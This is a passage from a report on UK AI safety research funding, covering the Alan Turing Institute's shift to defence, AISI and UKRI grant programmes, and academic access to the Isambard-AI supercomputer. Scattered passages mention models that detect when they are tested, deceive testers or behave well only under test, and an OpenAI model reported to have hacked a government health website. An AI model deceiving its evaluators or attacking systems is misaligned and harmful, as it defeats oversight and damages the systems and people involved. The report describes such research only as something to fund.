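In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. He wanted defence and national security at the core of the institute's work, and other research "reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also suggested new leadership and made future funding depend on "delivery of the vision" set out in his letter.

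In August, whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the Turing's leaders of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing in the charity's mission. The allegations concerned how the institute was run more than whether it should study defence. On 15 August, Innes and Gurr told Kyle that the Turing would "step up" its defence work, while keeping health and environment research that served the aims of the government or private funders (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025)). Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month, but the policy stayed in place.

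By the time the Turing announced its new programme in October, it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit. Computer Weekly links this to Kyle's letter, but the institute had planned a cut of about that size before he wrote it. His letter probably had more influence on which projects survived than on how many. The total includes research that finished or moved elsewhere, so it overstates what the country lost. The table shows what happened to the work most relevant to AI safety.

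| Area | What happened |
|---|---|
| CETaS | Continued under the October 2025 programme |
| Defence AI and AI for cyber defence | Both research centres continued |
| Protection of energy, transport and utilities from cyber-attacks | New mission in October 2025 |
| Digital society and public policy | Leaders allegedly told staff that these did not interest ministers |
| Interpretability and evaluation of language models | The Turing advertised for a scientist to lead this in October 2026 |

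The remark about digital society was made at a staff meeting after Innes resigned, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). If it is accurate, the "fair digital society" that UKRI promised with the £100 million lost its political support within about 18 months. Leslie's guide remains usable whatever happens to the team behind it, but somebody would have to revise it to cover AI agents and other systems that barely existed in 2019.

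UKRI's next review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, came out over Easter 2026. It reported clear evidence of scientific excellence, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted the Turing to bring back external scientific advice, give important partners seats on its board and agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. UKRI had funded a strategy with three challenges only two years earlier, so the institute was poorly aligned partly because the government had changed its mind. That does not excuse the poor value for money or the weak governance, which Jennings's panel had already criticised in a different form when it found financial oversight insufficient.

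### British-owned models

George Williamson became chief executive in May 2026. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI* reports that in October he told The Guardian the UK should not rely solely on foreign AI systems that it cannot check or control and that their owners could restrict or switch off. UA.News adds that in June the US government temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's newest models abroad. Leading laboratories also asked that Britain's AI Security Institute not receive models for testing until its American counterpart had checked them. This request matters directly for safety because it would give British testers less time to find a fault before release.

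Williamson doesn't expect Britain to match the largest laboratories' spending. Recursive Superintelligence, which UCL's Tim Rocktäschel co-founded, launched with several times the funding of the Turing's five-year award. Williamson instead proposes smaller models that the country would own and start-ups could use.

The case for such models depends on how people would use them. Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on an American model and misranks 2% of patients, while a smaller British model would misrank 3%, and nurses working alone 6%. If the hospital lost the American model for two weeks a year and the nurses took over, the yearly average would be about 2.2%, still better than using the British model all year. The British model would be the better choice only if the American one were unavailable for more than a quarter of the year. But as a reserve in a department that sees 300 people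 a day, the British model would prevent about 126 misrankings during those two weeks. And if a foreign government cut off access during a crisis, every hospital using the American model would need a substitute at once.

In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, recommended something like this combination. It urged ministers to keep access to the most advanced systems while developing some domestic capability, and to explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services (Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026).

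On 23 October, the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* to lead research on training and compressing models, along with interpretability and evaluation. The institute argues in the advert that reliance on external models limits the UK's ability to scrutinise frontier systems closely enough for "robust AI safety". Owning a model does help, because researchers who train it themselves know what data it learned from and can examine every weight, whereas a company may let outsiders do little more than send its model questions.

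But the post covers "medium-scale" training, and the behaviour that worries safety researchers most may appear only in larger models. A small British model that cannot distinguish a test from real use would be a poor subject for studying how models deceive their testers. Owning a model also does not make it aligned. The Turing's models could help researchers develop inspection methods, but they would still have to try those methods on the American systems.

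### The dispute over what universities lose

In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, said that the Turing should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", with an entirely new board (UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*). It accused the institute of falling behind the frontier of AI research, spreading itself too thinly and ignoring defence. The criticism about defence was unfair, given CETaS and the Turing's two defence centres. The criticism that it was spread too thinly was better founded, because even the new core funding of £20 million a year would have given 104 projects less than £200,000 each, before rent and administration, although the Turing also had other income.

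Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, did not object to some defence research, but he called a nearly exclusive focus on it "a perversion" of the institute's original mission. He wanted a body that could give the government dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI. That would be difficult for an institute whose funding depends on carrying out a minister's vision, whatever its subject. Jennings's panel had made independence a defining feature of a national institute. The technology department replied that the Turing is independent, but that it relies heavily on public money and the government may fairly have some say in its future. A minister can reasonably choose which subjects to fund, but Kyle's letter also sought a say over who leads the institute, which is harder to defend.

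Both sides could accept the test in Kyle's letter, that the Turing should do what companies and individual universities cannot or would not do, but they disagree about which work passes it. Christian de Vartavan argued in Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* for a separate defence institute, because defence research needs security clearances and special facilities that a civil institute lacks. He also listed the bodies that already work on defence or security, including the Ministry of Defence's AI centre and the AI Security Institute. His list weakens the claim that defence was neglected. But it also includes the defence centre that the Turing runs with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, so the Turing evidently has some of what he says it lacks. Ethics does not pass the test easily either, because Edinburgh and the Responsible AI UK consortium already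 study it.

The strongest argument for a broad institute is therefore that it brings researchers together. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the new focus could exclude many academics, and that people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute. The loss would be uneven, since some universities had already felt excluded. Other organisations can also bring researchers together, as Responsible AI UK did with its partners at the 2025 symposium in Northumbria. However, a symposium connects researchers less closely than a shared project does, because people who meet for a few days do not usually pool their data or staff.

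Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* reported on 30 November 2026 that a midterm review had found "positive progress". This makes closure harder to justify, at least for now. But the finding is about the institute's direction, and Williamson had been in charge for only about six months, too short a time for much of his research programme to produce results.

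The new institute could offer better value for money and still be less open to universities. According to the October advert, the Turing's scientist will work with universities, but also in classified settings where necessary. Academics without clearance could not join a classified project or read its results. Much security research can be public, as CETaS's disinformation report was, so how much universities lose will depend partly on how much of its new work the Turing publishes.

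## Grants from the AI Security Institute and UKRI

Academics who can no longer join projects at the Turing can still apply for grants. AISI has run three grant programmes on AI safety or security, all separate from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. UKRI has far more money for AI research but treats safety as one aim among several.

| AISI programme | Announced | Applications | Size of each grant | Total |
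|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | over 300 | up to £200,000 | at most £4 million |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | over 100 in three months | £50,000–£200,000 | £5 million |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | over 800 | £50,000–£1 million | over £27 million |

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

Systemic risks come from the way AI fits into hospitals, markets, courts and other parts of society, so they can exist even when a model works as intended. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the assessment of bids to study such risks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, judged those on merit and potential impact, and AISI then chose 20, fewer than 7% of the applications. The government announced £8.5 million for the programme at its launch, but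 20 grants of up to £200,000 come to at most £4 million.

A UK university outside Oxford and Cambridge is the first-named organisation in 13 of the 20 projects. Oxford is named first in three and Cambridge in one. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and the company Newton's Tree are each named first in one. The 13 projects are at 11 universities, and Anglia Ruskin, Sussex and UCL also take part as partners.

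| University | First-named lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Coventry | Qian Lu | Computer-generated data in driverless vehicles |
| East Anglia | Farhana Ferdousi Liza | Resilience and accountability in AI |
| Edinburgh | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone | AI agents in games |
| Edinburgh | Alexander Serb | An AI guide for investment strategies |
| Glasgow | Mark McGill | AI in smart wearable devices |
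| Imperial | Marios Kogias | Running AI models confidentially |
| King's | Caitlin Bentley | Workers' skills for cyber-physical systems |
| King's | Yali Du | Cooperation among AI agents |
| Leeds | Syed Zaidi | AI agents in telecoms |
| Nottingham | Carl Macrae | Learning from AI safety incidents |
| Queen Mary | Gina Neff | Countering systemic risks in the workplace |
| Southampton | Shoaib Ehsan | Models that work out where a photograph was taken |
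| Ulster | John Keers | AI agents in judicial decisions |

Most of these projects study how AI is used more than how models work internally. Southampton's, for example, is about privacy. A model might work out someone's address from a photo of a cat on their windowsill by combining the shape of a lamp post, half a shop sign and the angle of the shadows. A reliability test would count the correct address as a success, even though it puts the person's privacy at risk.

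Coventry's project concerns synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to use in place of recordings of real roads. If a simulator gave every pedestrian a sharper outline than real people have at dusk, a detector trained on its images would do well in tests that used the same simulator but badly on the road. If several manufacturers bought that simulator, all their cars would share the fault.

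At Nottingham, Macrae is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. For example, if a triage assistant used at forty hospitals misread the same abbreviation once a year at each, staff at each hospital would see only one puzzling error, but a shared record would make it possible to see that all forty errors had the same cause.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest programme is about the models themselves. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it began with over £15 million for grants, plus up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in this area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.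 (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The successful projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the 60 projects share the whole £27 million, the average grant is about £450,000.

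The success rate for the alignment grants was 7.5%, close to that of the Systemic grants, but AISI did more of its selecting early. Only a quarter of the shortlisted Systemic bids succeeded, compared with 59% of the shortlisted alignment bids. AISI staff had helped the shortlisted alignment applicants to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged them. Staff who help to write proposals may also steer them towards AISI's own view of the problem. Rejecting bids early saves a lot of work. If a first application takes three days, the 700 or so that AISI turned down at that stage took about 2,100 working days, nearly ten years of one person's time, and full proposals would have taken much longer.

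AISI links to a full list of the awardees but does not say in its announcement how many are at UK universities. Of the three projects it describes, one is led from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one from Yale and MIT, and one from Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two more Stanford grants, so Stanford has at least three of the 60.

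The Yale and MIT project applies the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. One of its subjects is memory. Developers can make an AI system forget, which employers can't do with their staff. An inspector could therefore give a system the same chance to cheat a hundred times without it learning from earlier attempts that it was being tested.

Another grant went to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to study how well models detect that someone is testing them. It pays for five full-time researchers for two years. British safety-case writers badly need this research and can use it if the results are public. But the grant also builds up an experienced research group in Germany rather than in the UK.

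Papers supported by the fund had begun to appear by September 2026. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which credits both the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, concerns a stage between a model's main training and its final training as an assistant, when developers can train the model on documents about how it should behave. The researchers used AI to help devise and run their experiments, so a grant of this kind may now fund more research than one would expect from the number of staff.

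In February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both promised a second round for the summer. By August, AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. This was awkward for anyone who had spent the spring preparing a bid, particularly as AISI had encouraged researchers new to alignment to apply. A mathematician who has to give up a year of other work to enter the field needs to know that funding will still be available.

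### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund has £5 million for research on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world can apply. The money would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) changed the payment terms of its Challenge Fund after complaints from potential applicants. It had planned to pay only when a project ended, but its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced monthly payments in arrears and guidance on eligible costs. Under the old terms, the recipient of a one-year, £200,000 grant would have been £200,000 out of pocket by the end of the project. Under the new terms, it would be out of pocket by about £17,000 for each month it waits for payment. A large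 university could have managed under the old terms, but a small charity probably could not have.

The fund decides on applications much faster than a typical research council. According to the timetable on its AI Security Institute page, applicants get a final decision roughly eight to ten weeks after submitting the first form.

### UKRI's larger budget

UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, about £400 million a year. That makes AI its biggest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The total includes work that UKRI carries out for the technology department, and those plans may change. The Alignment Project's £27 million, which came from many funders, would be less than 2% of the £1.6 billion.

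The strategy does not divide the £1.6 billion among its six priorities, so it does not show how much is for safety. One priority is responsible and trustworthy AI. UKRI wants regulated industries to be using AI systems with "demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability" by 2031, a goal that suits groups like York's. Alignment appears only in the foreword, in a list of issues to consider that also includes environmental impact.

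The first major investment under the strategy was in SOFAIR and BOLD, the laboratories led from UCL and Oxford. UKRI had planned to fund a single laboratory with £40 million but decided to fund two with up to £60 million between them, which is more than twice the total for all 60 projects in the Alignment Project. SOFAIR will develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. The two directors expect the results to be more accurate and better aligned with human needs, but safety is not the main subject of either laboratory.

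In November 2026, UKRI (2026) announced more than £39 million for 20 Turing AI Fellows, an average of nearly £2 million each. EPSRC runs the fellowships. Three fellows hold posts meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK, and the other 17 are experts in other fields who will use AI in their work. Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's will improve measurements of neutrinos, subatomic particles that could help inspectors monitor nuclear reactors. Neil Cummins at the London School of Economics will study more than a million handwritten wills.

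In its announcement, UKRI promises advances in "nuclear safety", by which it means using AI to make reactors safer. Jocelyn Monroe's fellowship at Oxford is closer to AI safety. She will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for finding extremely rare events. Safety cases are hard to complete because of rare failures, so her methods might also be useful well outside physics.

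UKRI promises to give projects the tools and training to develop AI responsibly, and to make these compulsory where appropriate, so it could say that it promotes safety across all its AI funding. These measures may stop a fellow from building a medical tool carelessly. But training researchers to follow good practice does not produce new methods, and nobody yet knows what good practice is for a model that behaves well only during tests.

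### What a year is long enough for

The Systemic grants last 12 months. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £200,000 pays for two. A university that needs four months to hire them has eight months left for the research. Short grants therefore favour groups that already have suitable staff. They also can't fund a whole doctorate.

A year is long enough for some useful work, probably including the Turing's report on AI-enabled disinformation. Short projects also suit tests of current models, which can become outdated before a four-year project ends. But a year may be too short to study how automation affects operators' skills, one of AISI's stated themes for the Systemic grants. A nurse might take years to lose the ability to rank patients without help, and a 12-month study would probably miss the decline.

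AISI calls the Systemic awards "seed grants", which implies that the best projects can grow later. Such grants are a reasonable way to explore a new field with little money, but they work only if more funding is available when they run out. AISI cancelled its plans for a second round of its separate alignment programme, which shows how uncertain later funding can be. UKRI has a better arrangement for its two laboratories, because it holds back most of their money until after an assessment and so can stop a failing project without limiting every project to a year.

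### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for 12 average grants. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. AISI is therefore taking research money from some companies whose models it tests.

Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that the field needed independent teams to test different assumptions. This is a good argument for OpenAI to pay outsiders. A shared fund is better than direct contracts because AISI runs the selection, and AISI mentions no role for donors in its account of that process.

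Donors can still influence a fund without choosing its projects. A fund seeking another £5.6 million has a reason to avoid supporting research that would embarrass OpenAI. The fund's focus also suits the companies, since it pays for ways to reduce the risks of misaligned systems, and a study of whether anyone should build such systems would be a poor fit. This is more worrying for ethicists like those at Edinburgh than for engineers.

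The advisory board raises a separate concern about conflicts of interest, because it includes Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board, and Bengio, whose organisation LawZero won a grant. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing the winners. LawZero may well have deserved its grant, but outsiders would find that easier to believe if AISI published which advisers and reviewers had stepped aside from which decisions.

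Company support is even more prominent in the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits will probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. But if the lab builds its methods around these companies' models, it may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

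### Security and the October Budget

AISI launched the Challenge Fund less than three weeks after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The fund's emphasis on misuse and critical systems fits the new name. The Systemic grants, which AISI had announced under its old name, covered a wider range of social questions, including trade union members' training and the privacy of people near someone wearing a smart device. If AISI had run only these two programmes, its critics would have had strong evidence that it was abandoning the broader meaning of safety.

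The Alignment Project is evidence against that reading, because it shows that AISI still funds alignment research under its new name. AISI launched it five months after the name change, and it is at least five times the size of either of the others. Its call for proposals describes the danger as a threat to "collective security", but the research is about how to build systems that do what people intend.

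Ministers reply that security makes the benefits of AI possible. The government told Parliament in February 2025 that its plans for growth depended on reducing the risks of AI (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The Treasury made the same case in October 2026, when it announced an extra £120 million for AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health website. Two days earlier, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

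According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the £120 million is part of more than £415 million for AI security in the Budget. techUK, an industry group, had asked for more AISI funding. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Other bodies received money to study some social questions. The AI Economics Institute, for example, received £23 million over three years to study jobs, productivity and living standards. That could help researchers who study work, but it is of little use to those who study judges' use of AI or the privacy risks of wearable devices.

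The new money would let AISI fund universities on a much larger scale. A quarter of it would be £30 million, more than the whole Alignment Project, without any company having to contribute. But the Treasury says the £120 million is for AISI's testing and research and for technical standards. It doesn't mention grants or say how many years the money has to last. AISI could spend all of it on its own staff and computers. That might be the quickest way to test new models, but it would leave university researchers waiting for the grant programmes that AISI said in August it expected to run.

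## Isambard-AI and access to computing

Research grants pay mainly for people, but experiments on language models also need specialised chips, which few university departments can afford in large numbers. Alignment Project grants can come with cloud credits. Other academics can apply for free use of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded computing for AI research. Its most powerful machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol.

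### Why safety research needs large computers

Some safety research needs hardly any computing of its own. For their debates and war games, Khan at UCL and Payne at King's sent questions to commercial models, so most of the computing ran on the companies' computers. But companies rarely let outsiders see or change the weights of their best models, so researchers who want to do either usually download an open model and run it on chips they control.

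Memory is an immediate obstacle. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of its fastest memory, so the model needs two chips to run. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 12 chips. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters need far fewer.

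Research on a model's internals also produces a lot of data. Edinburgh's spectral editing, for instance, begins by recording activations. A typical model of this size has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token (a word or part of a word). Recording them all takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 130 terabytes for 100 million tokens.

Researchers have to repeat fine-tuning experiments because two runs that differ only in the order of the training documents can produce models that behave differently. For example, a team testing whether fine-tuning a model on documents about honesty makes it less likely to deceive its testers might compare four sets of documents and three training methods. Repeating each combination five times would take 60 runs.

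### The machine in the car park

Isambard-AI launched on 17 July 2025 at a cost of £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the total, including electricity and support staff, at over £300 million for five to six years of service. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a conventional processor with a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind AI developers use. The university's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs it from prefabricated units in a car park on the edge of the city.

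The power supply determined Isambard-AI's size. The University of Bristol proposed 3,000 chips in July 2023, but the government asked for as many as would fit within the 5 megawatts available. Cooling adds about 6% to the electricity the computer uses, compared with 90% to 100% for older air-cooled machines, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. In November 2025 Isambard-AI ranked 11th on the TOP500, the international list of the fastest supercomputers.

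DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes commercial AI campuses under construction in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Europe that will each exceed 1 gigawatt, at least 200 times Isambard-AI's power supply.

### How academics get time

According to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025), the government controls most of the machine's time and Bristol has a 5% share. The table lists the main routes to access, with awards measured in chip-hours (one chip for one hour).

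| Route | Who can apply | Chip-hours per project | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers | up to 10,000 | Any time |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | up to 20,000 | Any time |
| AI Open Access | Researchers and developers in six priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Closed on 17 July 2026 |
| Bristol's share | Permanent academics at Bristol | considerably less than Gateway | Any time |
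| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a state fund | up to 1 million | Through the fund |

Most academics start with Gateway. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A member of staff briefly reviews each application and places it in one of three tiers. UKRI awards time every fortnight, starting with the top tier. If there isn't enough for everyone, it draws lots, with priority for newcomers. Projects have three months to use their hours. A project that has used 90% of them can ask for another 50%, which brings the maximum to 15,000 hours.

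Larger awards depend on occasional calls. Under the *AI open access call*, the earliest start date was 24 August 2026, more than five weeks after the deadline. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals, grouped so that their scores could not affect their own ranking. Academic projects needed a leader at lecturer level or above, which ruled out most postdoctoral researchers. By November the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed guidance only for Gateway and Rapid Access, so an academic who needed 50,000 hours for one experiment had to wait for another call.

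Neither of the two main academic routes reserves computing time for safety research. In 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues called safety and trustworthiness a priority for the AIRR, because the government had announced Isambard-AI shortly before its 2023 summit on AI safety. The six priority areas in the 2026 call were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A safety team could apply under the first, which includes new algorithms, but would have to present its work as contributing to scientific discovery. Gateway is a better fit, since its examples of suitable research include resistance to attack, clear explanations and the detection of bias.

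AISI has guaranteed access. DSIT promised it a dedicated track for testing models and analysing risks, and left AISI to decide how to use the time. Academics benefit only if AISI shares that time or works with them.

### What 10,000 chip-hours can buy

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, which supply 130,752 chip-hours a day, so a full Gateway award equals about 1 hour and 50 minutes on the whole machine. Spread over three months, the award keeps four or five chips running continuously. A 1-gigawatt campus with similar chips would supply the same number of chip-hours in about half a minute.

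That is still enough for a lot of fine-tuning. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report a top speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second for each chip, but only for very low-precision arithmetic. Training usually needs more precision, and chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At a tenth of the top speed, one run takes about 29 chip-hours, and the 60 runs of the honesty experiment take 1,750. Even if everything took three times as long, the team would use about half its award.

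Training a useful language model from scratch takes far more GPU time than a Gateway award provides. Meta reported using 1.46 million hours on the same type of GPU to train the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters and came out in 2024. That is equal to 146 Gateway awards, and slightly more than the largest award in the open access call. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight months.

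Academics can train much smaller models instead. By the same estimate, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 chip-hours, so a Gateway award would be enough to train dozens of them. Such models are useful for studying how training data affects behaviour, though they are probably too weak for research on how models detect that they are being tested.

### Safety projects on Isambard-AI

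Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The university lists safety and security among the projects' subjects, alongside dementia, air pollution and the health of dairy cows. One project examines how to train AI agents to be secure and how easy they are to corrupt. Another looks for bias related to skin tone in apps that detect skin cancer.

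AISI has used the machine since its pilot phase, for everything from daily coding to training large models, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). The university says this work informs government policy.

None of these accounts reports what the safety projects found. They are good evidence that safety researchers use Isambard-AI, but they don't show how much of its computing time those researchers get or whether their work there made any model safer. A list of the computing time awarded to safety projects, with the hours used and the papers produced, would answer the first question and help with the second.

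### Zenith, Edinburgh and the 2030 target

The government plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". An AI exaflop is a billion billion low-precision calculations a second. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, still had the same number of chips as when the AIRR launched. In October, UKRI replaced Dawn on its Gateway page with Zenith, a new Cambridge machine built with the chip company AMD. Much of the expansion may come late in the decade, since DSIT expects annual investment to exceed £300 million only in 2029.

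The AIRR will also include rented cloud computing. A pilot in July 2026 offered up to £400,000 of it per project, but the *Cloud access call* was open for just a week and only to small and medium-sized firms.

After coming to power, the Labour government shelved a separate supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, then revived it a year later, according to ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*. It will cost up to £750 million and replace ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. In September 2026 Narayan signed the beam that completed the frame of its building (EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026)). DSIT had planned for the machine to come online in 2027, but LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* gives a date of around spring 2028.

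The Edinburgh machine should reach at least one exaflop in the precise arithmetic needed to simulate weather or aircraft engines, about five times as much as Isambard-AI. It will run AI work too, but safety researchers will have to share it with climate scientists, engineers and chemists. Smaller machines will help some of these researchers sooner. UKRI is spending £76 million on four, at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and UCL, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. UCL's will have more than 37,000 conventional processor cores, which suit many kinds of science but are a poor substitute for GPUs in language model research.

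### Is computing the real constraint?

Every call for time on Isambard-AI in its first year was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol. This is limited evidence of a shortage, because people tend to ask for more of anything that is free. The cost of the time is a better guide. If the chips were never idle, £300 million over five and a half years would come to about £1.15 per chip-hour. At that rate, a Gateway award would be worth about £11,500, or six weeks' work by a researcher who costs £100,000 a year with overheads. In a small experiment, the researcher costs more than the computing. The largest open access award would be worth about £1.6 million, more than the biggest Alignment Project grant.

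AIRR awards include no money for salaries. If a university won a Gateway award and then took four months to hire someone, its computing hours would expire before that person arrived. Newcomers also need technical help, because some software must be adapted to Isambard-AI's conventional processors, which use a different instruction set from those in most servers. BriCS's *Applying for Access* says that there is no general access for development and testing, and that Gateway projects are meant to include this work. A doctoral student who spent six weeks on it would have half the award period left for research.

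techUK notes that the government's own roadmap names skills, software and scattered access arrangements as the main obstacles besides the machines themselves. UKRI has awarded £9 million to Warwick, Southampton, Edinburgh, UCL and Imperial to build up technical skills. That is a small sum next to the cost of the hardware, and company salaries make experienced engineers hard to keep.

Chips and engineers would not be enough for research on the most capable models, where access to closed models matters more than anything the AIRR can offer. In tests, OpenAI found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor, but academics can't look inside the model to find out why unless OpenAI lets them. They could train an open model to deceive and practise catching it, but a method that works on that model might miss deception that arose unintentionally. The Turing's planned medium-sized models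 would not fill this gap.

Computing is the main constraint on research into choices that developers make before training, such as how to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. To test such a choice properly, researchers would have to train several models from scratch on different data and compare them. Training twelve models like the smallest Llama 3.1 would take about 17.5 million chip-hours, or more than four months on the whole of Isambard-AI. If the government meets its 2030 target, the expanded AI Research Resource (AIRR) could do the same work in about a week.

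## Tests for a UK academic safety community

Members of a research community recognise a problem as shared, use one another's results and train students who will carry on the work. Sharing a supercomputer or a funder is not enough, because two teams can do that and never read each other's papers. Six signs make it possible to check for the closer ties of a community.

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
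| Shared problem | Do the groups describe the same danger, and would they accept the same result as progress? |
| Papers | Do researchers at different universities write together and cite one another? |
| Venues | Do they meet regularly at events about safety, as well as at those of their own disciplines? |
| Training | Do students learn more than their supervisor's part of the subject, and meet students from other places? |
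| Careers | Can somebody go from a PhD to a permanent post without leaving the subject? |
| Identity | Do people say they belong, even when no grant depends on it? |

No single sign is enough to show that a community exists, because rival groups may cite each other constantly and friends from one PhD programme may go on to unrelated work. A community, unlike a list of grant-holders, should also outlast any one grant.

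The 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants look more like such a list. According to the UK AI Security Institute, only four of the projects join two British universities: Cambridge with Anglia Ruskin, East Anglia with Sussex, Glasgow with Edinburgh, and Southampton with UCL. Small one-year grants suit single teams, so this is weak evidence about the whole field.

A community also differs from a group of researchers who live in the same city. King's, Imperial, UCL, AISI and Google DeepMind are all in London, so their staff can easily meet. If they collaborate only because they are neighbours, they will have few ties to researchers in York or Edinburgh, even those who work on the same question.

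### Different statements of the problem

Three doctoral centres have had to explain their subject to applicants. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI), run by King's and Imperial, does so in *Training the next generation of experts*. It calls a system safe when researchers "can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and trustworthy if the average user can have well-placed confidence in it. STAI concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit statements that people can read and programs can check.

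York's centre, SAINTS, starts from the fact that systems and their surroundings change after deployment. Its bid, as summarised by UKRI (2023), gives the example of a cancer-screening service that has to adapt to regional differences in care and new medical knowledge without endangering patients or worsening health inequalities. Proving that the service behaved correctly on its first day would help but would not be enough.

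Edinburgh's centre focuses on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Virtual Open Day for 2026/2027 starts* (UKRI AI CDT in Designing Responsible NLP, 2025) lists five ways in which NLP is currently irresponsible: biased data and models, opaque models, too simple a view of social life, regulation that lags behind, and damage to people's autonomy and skills. The presentation also depicts a technology company with seven teams, one of which is safety.

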